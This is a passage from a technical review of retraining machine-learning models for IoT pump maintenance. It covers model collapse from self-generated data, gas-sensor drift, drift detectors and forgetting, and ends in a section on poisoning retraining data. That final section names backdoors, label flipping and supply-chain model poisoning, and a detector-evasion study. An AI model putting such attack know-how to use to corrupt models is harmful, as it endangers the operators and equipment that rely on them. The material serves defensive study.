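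All of this assumes that the pumps have not changed. Littlewood and colleagues note that their results apply equally to an unchanged system in a new environment. Their example is the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers wrongly believed would face no harsher conditions in Ariane 5. If the contractor fits new bearings, the company therefore can't rely on the old version's evidence just because it kept that version. The 30,000 demands were on pumps with the old bearings, and the company would have to show that the new ones make a burst no harder to predict.

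## Experiments on training with self-generated data

Evidence about an old version is even harder to reuse if the new version was trained on the old one's output, because both may make the same mistakes. To measure the effect of such training, researchers train a model, use its output to train the next one, and repeat this for several generations. They test each generation on real data. Most experiments use text or images, so their results do not apply directly to pumps.

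### Language models without their original text

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write a continuation of each block. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

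They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any real text, performance fell by what the paper reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28, which does not fit the starting value of 34, or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the plots in an earlier version of the paper as a rise followed by a plateau, 12.5% to 50% above the first model. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

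The text got worse in ways that an average doesn't show. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Most of the output had moved towards sequences that the first model was likely to generate, but some of it was text that the first model would never have generated.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new dataset as large as the original. The researchers either replaced the previous data with it or added it to all the data collected so far. The table gives the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories.

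| Model | First generation | Fourth, data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The same, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

In the first row, replacing the data tripled perplexity from about 6 to 18 in ten generations. Sampling at low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, raised it to about 19,000. Of the conditions in these experiments, low-temperature sampling is the most similar to a pump model that labels every reading with the more likely outcome.

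Keeping the earlier data also gave later generations more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew to the same size but contained nothing from earlier rounds. The fourth generation's loss in this control was 2.18. Size therefore explains about a third of the difference between the loss with replaced data (2.39) and with accumulated data (1.74), and keeping the earlier data explains the rest. The "real" stories were written by larger language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this matters little when comparing ways to handle data.

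### Images that lose their details

The same team trained eight generations of a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, starting from 40,000 examples. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, most of the degradation occurred in the first generation trained on synthetic data. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed roughly constant.

Accumulation worked less well for a model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. With replacement, all the generated faces eventually looked alike. With accumulation, the model continued to produce men and women, but glasses and accessories became rare. It could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph of someone wearing them. A pump simulator could fail in the same way, producing convincing traces of common faults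 but omitting the rare fault it was built to simulate.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) compared three ways of repeatedly retraining image models from scratch. In the first, each generation trained only on synthetic images. In the second, the training data also included a fixed set of real images, and in the third, new real images were added every round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the arrangement with new real images avoided degradation.

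Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as an image-recognition network represents them. A lower FID is better. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, which kept a fixed set of real faces and added synthetic ones each generation, the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

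More recent results with new real images are encouraging. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, trained repeatedly on small photographs with a fixed share of synthetic images. As long as some of the images were real, the FID was better than its initial value in every round, even though the training procedure did not distinguish real images from synthetic ones. With only synthetic images, the FID never improved but stayed bounded. When three quarters of the images were synthetic, removing them would have improved the final result considerably, so the synthetic images reduced the improvement but did not prevent it.

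### When variety increases

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, found that model collapse does not always involve a loss of variety, although many accounts describe it that way. They fine-tuned two models for ten generations on their own output, starting from 1,000 captioned photographs. The models were Stable Diffusion, which turns captions into images, and BLIP-2, which writes captions for images.

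The images lost variety about four times as fast as when the researchers fine-tuned the model on real photographs. The captions became more varied, and by the tenth generation the captioning model used about 200 more distinct tokens than one fine-tuned on human captions, but its grammar had deteriorated. One measure of how well the captions matched the images improved until the third generation and then declined, while another improved until the fifth. An operator who stopped the test after three generations could have concluded that self-training was beneficial.

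The image model also drifted in ways that nobody had requested. Its colours became more saturated with each generation, and prompts naming an occupation produced more images of women. When the researchers reduced the saturation of the synthetic images after each round, the shift towards women mostly reversed. The training procedure could cause a similar drift in a pump model, such as a slow rise in the vibration level it treats as normal, even if the pumps and sensors had not changed.

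### Frozen models and other countermeasures

Hu and colleagues then tried several ways to slow the decline. The table gives results after ten generations. The caption score, BLEU-4, measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with human-written ones, so higher is better.

| Training data | Images (FID) | Captions (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
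| The same, generated with two different settings | 241.3 | 0.024 |
| Output of the original model only | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| Own output mixed with that of another, frozen model | 194.2–207.3 | 0.071 |
| Own output, relabelled by a frozen model of the other type | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Own output, relabelled by a model that also retrains | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The frozen models had learned from human data and did not change during the experiment. Adding one helped, but two models retrained on each other's output did worse than one model on its own. The improvement in relabelled captions is uncertain because the variation between groups of test images was as large as the gain. Putting "Synthetic image of" before each caption reduced the FID to 244.5. A meaningless "#" reduced it to 245.2, so the benefit, if there was one, did not come from labelling the images as synthetic.

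This suggests that an IoT company should be careful about letting two models label data for each other. If a vibration model and a temperature model are both retrained every month on each other's labels, neither has a fixed reference. Freezing one model would give the other a fixed reference, but only until a change such as the new bearings makes the frozen model's labels wrong.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the loss function in *FORTIFAI*. A model tends to assign a high probability to its own text. Their method therefore ignores tokens to which the model already assigns more than a chosen probability, such as 0.9, so that training concentrates on less predictable ones.

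The experiment used two language models with about a billion parameters each, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and ran in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the entire previous dataset, and the researchers added a batch of new human text. The human share fell from 100% at the first stage to about 15% at the sixth. The researchers measured memory for facts by checking whether the model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one. Guessing scores 50%, and they defined failure as a score below 75%.

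On the oldest batch of text, which the model had rewritten in every generation, LLaMA failed between the first and second generations with the ordinary loss but lasted three generations with the new one. The researchers report a 2.3-fold improvement, although they give 1.7 in their conclusion.

Their broader tests are less favourable. For LLaMA trained on Wikipedia text, the average over three benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with the ordinary loss and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the new one. The new loss gave a better model at the start and the end, but the decline was about the same size. It seems to improve training in general and preserve old facts for longer, but not to stop the model getting worse.

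The method might suit a classifier that labels some of its own data. Its confident labels would not affect training, while an unexpected breakdown would have its full effect. This is the opposite of the usual practice of training on the most confident labels, so it would need testing on pumps before anyone relied on it. Labels just below the threshold would still affect training, and these include many of the model's mistakes. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because in a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

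### Finding the synthetic records

Some countermeasures require the developer to know which records are synthetic. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes SIMS, a method that uses a model's own images as examples of what to avoid, and reports that the method can fully prevent degradation even without new real data. If real images were mistaken for synthetic ones, such a method would push the model away from the real data.

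If nobody recorded where the data came from, a developer can try to infer it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of text by its range of vocabulary, its share of rare phrases and how much several small language models disagree about it. The score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from a held-out type of generator.

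Removing the text suspected of being synthetic was riskier. Contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the follow-up test, so removal had no loss to reverse, and removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. All the tests were small and in English. An IoT company can avoid having to guess which records are synthetic by marking the origin of each one.

### Why researchers disagree about the danger

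Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data. They write that even a small proportion of such data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues think the danger that future models will become useless is overstated, and expect no catastrophic loss of average performance if developers keep real data and continue to add more. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast.

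Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some authors use the term for any increase in error compared with training on real data, others only for error that grows without limit, and others for the disappearance of rare cases. The experiment in which the FID doubled and then levelled off is a collapse under the first definition but not the second. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser paper, so the two sceptical papers aren't independent.

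A plateau at twice the original error would be a failure for a pump company, whatever researchers call it. If the model initially misses 20% of breakdowns and levels off at 40%, the company gains little from knowing that the rate will not rise further.

The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from how the experimenters treated the real data.

| Experiment | Original real data | New real data | Result |
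|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, first setting | Discarded | None | Perplexity rises |
| Shumailov and colleagues, second setting | A random 10% each round | None | Minor degradation |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacement | Discarded | None | Loss rises in every type of model |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation | All kept | None | Loss steady or lower, except for faces |
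| Alemohammad and colleagues, fixed real set | All kept | None | FID doubles, then levels off |
| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Rewritten by the latest model | One batch per stage | Old facts lost early, average scores fall |
| *Model Collapse Is Avoidable* | – | A fixed share each round | FID improves |

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed their experiment to meet the conditions that Schaeffer and colleagues consider realistic, and new human text arrived at every stage. But the latest model rewrote the older text each time, so the original wording did not accumulate, which probably explains why the model forgot the oldest batch so quickly. An archive of the original records would have prevented that particular loss.

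The amount of synthetic data matters too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which image models deteriorated even though the data accumulated. The deterioration seems to have happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the entire existing collection. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that results for mixtures of real and synthetic data range from significant degradation to none.

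Experiments also differ in whether each generation starts from scratch or from the previous one's parameters. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), several image generators trained on one another's output for 50 rounds, each continuing from its own earlier parameters. In one set of results, the FID relative to its starting value fell and then levelled off, perhaps because the generators kept their earlier parameters, but in another it kept rising. *SIGMA* (2026) compares the effects of the two kinds of training using the same text and the same amount of data.

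In an earlier analysis, Bertrand and colleagues found that models can remain stable when each is trained starting from its predecessor, if the first model is good enough and the share of synthetic training data is low enough. Schaeffer and colleagues give this result little weight because, to their knowledge, no leading language model was trained that way. Their objection is weaker for IoT systems, where many operators make small updates to an existing model between full retrainings.

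### How far the results apply to IoT classifiers

Much of the reassurance from Schaeffer and colleagues depends on the size of the internet. In a simple model of repeated sampling, a larger dataset takes more generations to collapse to a single outcome. They calculate that, with around a quadrillion tokens of text available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

A pump company has much less data. Suppose it has records of 200 failures, five of them from a rare type of fault. If each month it replaced these with 200 records sampled from the previous month's set, the rare fault would have a little under a 50% chance of disappearing within a year. The average record would look much the same, so the company would have to count each type of fault separately to notice the loss.

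The company can avoid this by keeping the original 200 records, which take up little space in a cloud database. It could also recover from a bad version of the model by restoring an earlier one and retraining it on the archived records. Xie and Hu's warning that collapse is irreversible therefore applies mainly to an operator who has kept neither the original data nor earlier versions of the model.

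A device that learns on its own is in a worse position because it may have room for only a few hundred examples, so new ones replace old ones, and its own predictions may be its only labels. The wake-word detector described earlier works roughly like this, so it is closer to the replacement experiments than to the accumulation ones. Keeping a small protected set of real recordings in its memory would be a sensible precaution. In the Wikipedia experiment, keeping 10% of the original data was enough to keep the damage minor, but that figure may not hold for audio or vibration data.

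Four differences limit how far any of these results carry over:

- **Drift.** Most of the experiments test every generation on the same kind of data as the first one saw, so they can't show the harm that old records do after a change of bearings.
- **Duration.** Most of the experiments ran for ten generations or fewer. Monthly retraining passes that number within a year.
- **What the model produces.** A language model generates entire passages, whereas a pump model only labels real readings. The variety of those readings can't shrink as the variety of generated faces did.
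- **Interventions.** Nobody in these experiments acts on the output, and so the output can't change the real data that arrive next.

The last difference matters most for predictive maintenance. Xie and Hu note that researchers have studied collapse mainly in generative models, whose synthetic data imperfectly copy real data. A maintenance log can be wrong more systematically. Suppose that, for the 160 pumps a month that would have failed if crews had not responded to the alarms, the crews have time to inspect only 40 of the removed bearings, chosen at random. They correctly record that those 40 pumps would have failed, but the other 120 enter the log as healthy.

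A quarter of these labels are now correct. In the diffusion experiment, a model still improved when a quarter of its training images were real, but the pump model would learn from these labels that such readings carry a 25% risk, when the true risk is 100%. With the same year of older records and 50% alarm threshold as in the earlier example, the alarms would stop after about two years instead of one.

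If the company leaves out the 120 uninspected pumps, the risk estimated from the other 40 is correct. The company also has to count each of the 40 four times so that the training data contain the right number of failures overall. The 40 inspections can therefore correct the model almost completely if the database records which bearings were inspected, but can fail to correct it if the database doesn't.

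## Experiments on drift, monitoring and retraining with sensor data

Experiments with sensor data usually keep the model fixed while the real world changes, whereas most experiments on self-generated data keep the world fixed and let the models change. Researchers train a model on early readings, test it on later ones, and measure how much accuracy it loses and how much of the lost accuracy retraining restores. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012) provides a widely used dataset for this. Its sensors really aged, whereas many other drift datasets contain changes that researchers added afterwards.

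### Gas sensors over 36 months

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors. Over 36 months, researchers in a San Diego laboratory exposed the sensors to six gases, one at a time and at controlled concentrations. A classifier has to identify the gas from the measurements. Gas changes a sensor's electrical resistance, and some of it stays bound to the surface, so the sensor's response to the same gas slowly changes. The data are divided into ten batches, the first from months 1 and 2 and the last from month 36, with no recordings in the five months before the last batch. According to Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, this gap was deliberate and allowed the sensors to become contaminated.

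A classifier trained on part of any one of the first nine batches and tested on the rest of that batch was right about 99% of the time or more, so the sensors could still tell the gases apart. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) reports much lower accuracy when the training and test data came from different batches. The table gives the percentage of gases identified correctly. The first three columns of results use support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and the last uses a small neural network.

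| Test batch | Trained on batch 1 | Trained on the previous batch | Vote of classifiers from all earlier batches | Previous batch plus 20 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (months 3–10) | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 87.6 |
| 4 (months 14–15) | 50.9 | 90.1 | 92.5 | 85.6 |
| 6 (months 17–20) | 28.3 | 42.5 | 69.0 | 80.5 |
| 8 (months 22–23) | 20.1 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| 10 (month 36) | 34.5 | 22.6 | 65.0 | 45.6 |
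| Average, batches 2–10 | 38.9 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 84.5 |

By batch 8, the original classifier's accuracy was close to the 17% expected from guessing among six gases. Retraining on the previous batch raised average accuracy from 39% to 68%. On the last batch, however, the retrained classifier did worse than the original. It had been trained on only 470 measurements from months 24 and 30, and the sensors had become contaminated over the following five months.

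Vergara and colleagues' voting method did much better on that batch. It keeps one classifier from every earlier batch and gives more weight to those that were most accurate on the latest batch. A pump company could do the same with old versions of its model if it has somewhere to run them.

The method with the highest average in the table used twenty labelled measurements from the new batch. It counted an error on a new measurement 1,000 times as heavily as an error on an old one. An ordinary version of the network, trained on the same labels without this weighting, averaged only 63%, so adding a few new labels to a large archive may achieve little. The method also chose which measurements to label by comparing all the readings in the new batch, which a live system could do only after the batch had ended.

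Keeping all the old data also works well here. *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen, 2020) trained a neural network on all earlier batches and tested it on the next one. The network averaged 86.9% and scored 73.7% on the last batch. When it also received a summary of how the readings had changed from batch to batch, these figures rose to 88.2% and 76.3%. The task was easier than the one in the table because the study left out toluene, which is missing from batches 3 to 5.

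Newer work has made the task harder by withholding new labels for longer. Schaller and colleagues trained on batches 1 to 5 and tested on batches 6 to 10, up to 20 months later. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases of a gas the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that gas. None of 17 existing methods scored above 0.60, while their own automatically selected combination of models scored 0.76.

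Ageing sensors only partly explain these low scores. Toluene makes up 2% of the measurements in the first five batches and 17% in the last five. A classifier with so few examples of toluene would probably perform poorly even with new sensors, so the experiment measures the combined effect of sensor drift and a change in P(y).

Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, try to do without new labels. Their network adjusts itself after every reading, treating its own strongest response as the correct answer. They report that it was more accurate than the methods they compared it with in simulations on recorded sensor data. However, because the network generates its own labels, nothing corrects it if it starts to confuse two gases.

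### Why random splits overstate reliability

Researchers often test a classifier by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. On the gas data, Schaller and colleagues found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.98 in cross-validation but only 0.56 on later batches. The voting method's score fell from 0.98 to 0.29.

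As with the pump data, a random split puts measurements from the same weeks in both the training and test sets. The classifier is therefore never tested on sensors older than the ones it learned from, although in service the sensors will always be older. Readings close together in time can also be nearly identical. *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) points out that successive stretches of wearable sensor data often record the same activity. If one second of a walk is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model hardly has to generalise.

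Drift can even make a badly tested model look more accurate than it is. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, examined another dataset by Vergara's group, recorded with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel and ten gases. Under a random split, their classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each trial, about 20 seconds before the gas entered the tunnel. The experimenters had recorded the gases in separate blocks, sometimes weeks apart, so the classifier could infer the gas from how far the sensors' resting level had drifted. At least 17 publications had used the data to compare gas classifiers.

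Tests of intrusion detectors for IoT networks have the same weakness. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) studied 3.6 million traffic records, most of them from 126 recording sessions. When they split the records at random, so that one session could appear in both training and test data, the share of attacks detected was up to 14% higher than when they kept each session in only one of the two sets.

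Keeping sessions apart was not enough either, because the experimenters had recorded different types of attack on different days. A model could therefore recognise attacks by their date, which would be no use the following month. When Roy and Minu let one model see the time of each record, its average F1 rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. The size of this gain is uncertain, since the lower score varied by about eight points between three random splits of the sessions.

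A time-ordered test avoids this by training only on the past. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) used eight cutoff dates, training on all data before each cutoff and testing on the next block. F1 averaged 0.88, was 0.77 at worst, and tended to fall for later cutoffs. A model built to exploit the order of readings scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but its score also fell the most under stricter testing, by 0.12. Since results vary so much between cutoffs, the pump company should test a retraining procedure at several dates before trusting it.

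A test can be unrealistic even when its data are in time order. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which used general network traffic, a random forest detected 100% of known attacks under a random split and 99.5% when the test data came from later in the recording. In the later data, false alarms rose to 1.6% of harmless traffic, above the intended 1%. Leaving an attack type out of training had a much larger effect, cutting average detection of that type to 76% under the random split and 70% under the time-ordered one. The recording was short, so little had time to change. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however a researcher splits it.

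### How well drift detectors perform

Results for drift detectors depend on how experimenters count alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a fixed number of readings after a change as correct, further alarms in that window as repeats, and alarms outside it as false. With a limit of 1,000 readings, a detector that reacts after 1,100 is scored as having missed the change and raised a false alarm.

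Average delay can mislead as well, because it usually leaves out missed changes, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes. If one detector finds all ten changes after an average of 400 readings and another finds only two after an average of 50, the second appears eight times as fast. A useful comparison has to include delays, misses and false alarms.

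The table combines two benchmarks. *What Changed?* (2026) tested the first four detectors on artificial data streams, including SEA, a standard stream in which the rule linking inputs to labels changes. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested the other four by shifting individual input features after a 30-day period without drift.

| Detector | Labels | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
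| DDM (rise in the error rate) | Every result | Rate of 0.65 at default settings | Misses 5% of changes; delays of 21 to 660 readings |
| Page–Hinkley (a cumulative-sum test) | Every result | None after tuning | Then misses every change in SEA |
| ADWIN | Every result | None after tuning | Misses 60% of changes in SEA |
| D3 (separates old from new inputs) | None | None | Misses every change in the labelling rule |
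| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | None | Consistently low | Alarms on up to 90% of days with drift |
| LSDD (difference between densities) | None | Moderate | Less sensitive than Kolmogorov–Smirnov to small shifts |
| MMD (distance between distributions) | None | Very low | Almost none at default settings |
| Adversarial (classifier tells old from new) | None | Fall quickly with larger batches | Alarms on up to 46% of days, for larger shifts only |

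No detector in the first group both avoided false alarms and reliably detected real changes. None of the settings tried for DDM eliminated its false alarms on unchanging data. D3 failed, as theory predicts for a detector that uses only inputs. Even after tuning, the error-based detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, so an operator who retrained after every alarm would have done so for the wrong reason. *What Changed?* also proposes a monitor that tracks inputs and errors separately, and reports that it raised no false alarms and missed no changes. That result comes from ten random repetitions of streams chosen by the monitor's developers, and it needs an independent test on real sensors.

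The good result for Kolmogorov–Smirnov is narrower than it appears in the table. The experimenters shifted single features, which is the kind of change that test is designed to detect, and MMD might do better with other settings or with changes that affect several features together. They also measured only whether a detector flagged a shift, not whether the shift harmed a model.

Measurements of how much memory and energy drift detectors use on small devices are hard to find. The closest figures are in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026), which covers a detector of unusual sounds and vibrations, a different task that uses similar calculations. The detector's variants take up 24 to 40 KB of storage on a microcontroller and use an estimated 54 to 82 microjoules for each window of data.

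At one window a second, the higher figure comes to about 7 joules a day, or 26,000 joules over ten years, while an AA battery holds roughly 10,000 joules. Checking once a minute would use only about 430 joules in ten years, which a pump sensor's battery could easily supply. These figures leave out the energy for taking the readings and extracting features from them, and an error-based detector would also require the device to receive labels by radio.

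### Forgetting earlier conditions

Retraining a model in response to a genuine alarm can also harm it. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives an example from PAMAP2, a dataset of recordings from people wearing motion sensors. A model recognised the first person's activities with 85% accuracy. After further training on three more people, its accuracy on the first person fell to 40%, although that person's movements had not changed.

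Replay, a common remedy, mixes stored examples from earlier conditions into each new round of training. Another remedy penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (Hallak and Kem, 2025) presents a benchmark for both kinds of method, built from air-quality data divided among 12 clients. Replay helps only if the stored examples still apply, so the pump company should replay last winter's readings to prepare for next winter, but not readings from a bearing it no longer uses.

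Accuracy on recent data will not reveal forgetting. In July, a model that can no longer handle winter readings scores as well as one that still can. The company therefore needs a separate test set for each condition it expects to return.

### New errors behind a better average

A new version can also fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, even in familiar conditions and with higher average accuracy. Researchers call these errors negative flips. Suppose 200 pumps would fail in a month, and the company tests both versions on all of them:

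| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Old version missed | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The share of failures caught rises from 80% to 84%, but the new version misses 20 failures that the old one would have caught, an eighth of the old version's successes. The two percentages alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 32 such misses.

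These 20 failures may matter more than the 28 the company gains. If crews know that the old model does badly on one type of pump, they may inspect those pumps by hand. They don't do this for pumps on which the model used to be reliable, so the new errors are more likely to end in breakdowns.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) traces some negative flips to the addition of new classes, which can reduce the margin by which a model scores the right answer above the others for an old class. Training that preserves the old margins reduced negative flips on two standard image datasets without lowering overall accuracy. A pump model retrained to recognise a new type of fault might have the same problem.

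The operator can't easily predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared the old and new versions in six language model updates. The new errors were not simply the cases the old model had found hardest, and no single warning signal worked best for every update. Although language models differ a good deal from vibration classifiers, the result is a reason to examine all the disagreements between two versions, rather than only the readings on which the old version was unsure.

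### Scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining

Retraining can cause new errors, so doing it less often has benefits beyond saving money. Alarms could in principle limit retraining to times when something has changed. Dasari attributes the usual fixed schedule partly to a lack of empirical evidence about when a more complicated policy works better. Researchers studying drift detection mostly test whether a detector picks up a change, and less often whether acting on the alarm is worthwhile.

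In the gas data, retraining before every new batch beat keeping the original classifier on seven batches, tied on one and lost on one. An alarm based on errors would probably have triggered retraining before most of these batches anyway. Alarms should have a greater advantage where long periods pass without a change.

In the earlier example of the 2,000 pumps with new bearings, the old model catches only 30% of the 20 failures a month. A cumulative-sum test on this group, with the same settings as before (k = 0.3 and h = 5), raises an alarm after about 12 or 13 failures, or 19 days. A monthly schedule starts the next retraining on average 15 days after the change, so the alarm is no faster. With either policy, the new version has only about a dozen failures of the new bearings to train on.

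The alarm policy saves money in the months when nothing changes. With one real change and one false alarm a year, the company retrains twice instead of 12 times. But the policy works only if the company monitors the new bearings separately. Across the whole fleet, the share of missed failures rises from 20% to 25%, which is below the allowed 30%, so the test will probably not raise an alarm. Scheduled retraining would include the new bearings even if nobody noticed them.

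The cost also depends on how much data each retraining uses. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes between a sliding window, which keeps only recent data, and full-history retraining, which keeps everything. If the cost is proportional to the amount of data, the workload of the pump company over ten years is:

| Policy | Months of data processed |
|---|---|
| Every month, last 12 months of data | 1,374 |
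| Every month, full history | 7,260 |
| Every six months, full history | 1,260 |

Two full-history retrainings a year cost slightly less than monthly retraining on a one-year window. The company could therefore keep its old data and retrain less often for about the same money. Which policy leads to fewer missed failures depends on how often the pumps change and whether old conditions return. *When to retrain a machine learning model* adds that the operator has to forecast how each version will perform, because they must decide whether to retrain before anyone can measure the benefit.

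A sensible compromise is to retrain on a slow schedule, or sooner if an alarm goes off. The schedule limits how long an unnoticed change can persist, and the acceptance test can reject a version trained because of a false alarm. No result from the gas data or the detector benchmarks shows how much better this would be than using a schedule or alarms alone.

### What recorded data cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments replay recorded data, and in many the researchers chose the order of events. *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) added one family of attacks per period, starting with those that had the most examples because early training on rare ones would have been unstable. Real attackers have no reason to follow that order. *Toward Real-World IoT Security* (2025) trained on one IoT dataset and tested on another as if it were later, then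 swapped the two. This shows whether a detector works on a different network, but not whether it keeps working as a single network changes.

A replay also tends to make labels easier to obtain than they are in practice. In the gas experiment, a computer released each gas, so every label was correct and available immediately. The pump company's labels arrive later and can be wrong. A retraining policy that looks good with immediate, correct labels could therefore start each new version too late there, or train it on wrong labels.

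The largest gap in these experiments is how people act on a model's output. Recorded outcomes stay the same whichever version researchers test. If a company runs a new version on last year's pump readings, it can see which pumps that version would have flagged, but not which of them crews would have reached in time or how the resulting maintenance records would have affected the next version when it was retrained.

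## Experiments on poisoning through retraining data

People can also change training data deliberately. An attacker who wants pump failures to go unnoticed could try sending readings that the current model would misclassify. Monthly retraining offers another route, because this month's readings help train next month's model, which gives the attacker 120 chances over ten years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists a few real cases, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and the malware classifier of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. In each case, the attackers started after the model's release and relied on its developers to keep updating it.

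Retraining can also weaken an attack. In federated learning, most malicious behaviour planted through false updates fades if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly. However, it may persist in IoT systems, where a compromised sensor installed on a pump for ten years can take part in every round.

### Where the system is exposed

NIST's taxonomy separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. It also distinguishes attacks by their aim. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes its answers for a few chosen cases, and a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

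| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Some readings, but not their labels | Clean-label data poisoning |
| Maintenance records | Some labels | Data poisoning by label flipping |
| Federated updates | A device that trains and reports its result | Model poisoning |
| Supply and distribution of versions | A model or component from a supplier | Supply-chain model poisoning |

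Someone who breaks into the server that distributes new model versions could replace a model without altering any training data. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to traditional cybersecurity, but the pump company has to guard against both these attacks and data poisoning.

Availability attacks are usually the easiest to notice because they lower accuracy. Targeted attacks are harder to catch and may need little data. The number of poisoned examples needed to attack a subgroup is proportional to the subgroup's size, so hiding failures in 50 pumps of a rare type would take far fewer false records than hiding them across the fleet, and would barely change the average accuracy.

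### A network detector retrained every week

The classic experiment on slow poisoning is *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). It studied a detector for Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The detector learned from the previous week's traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few combinations of links along which traffic varied most, and flagged traffic that did not fit them.

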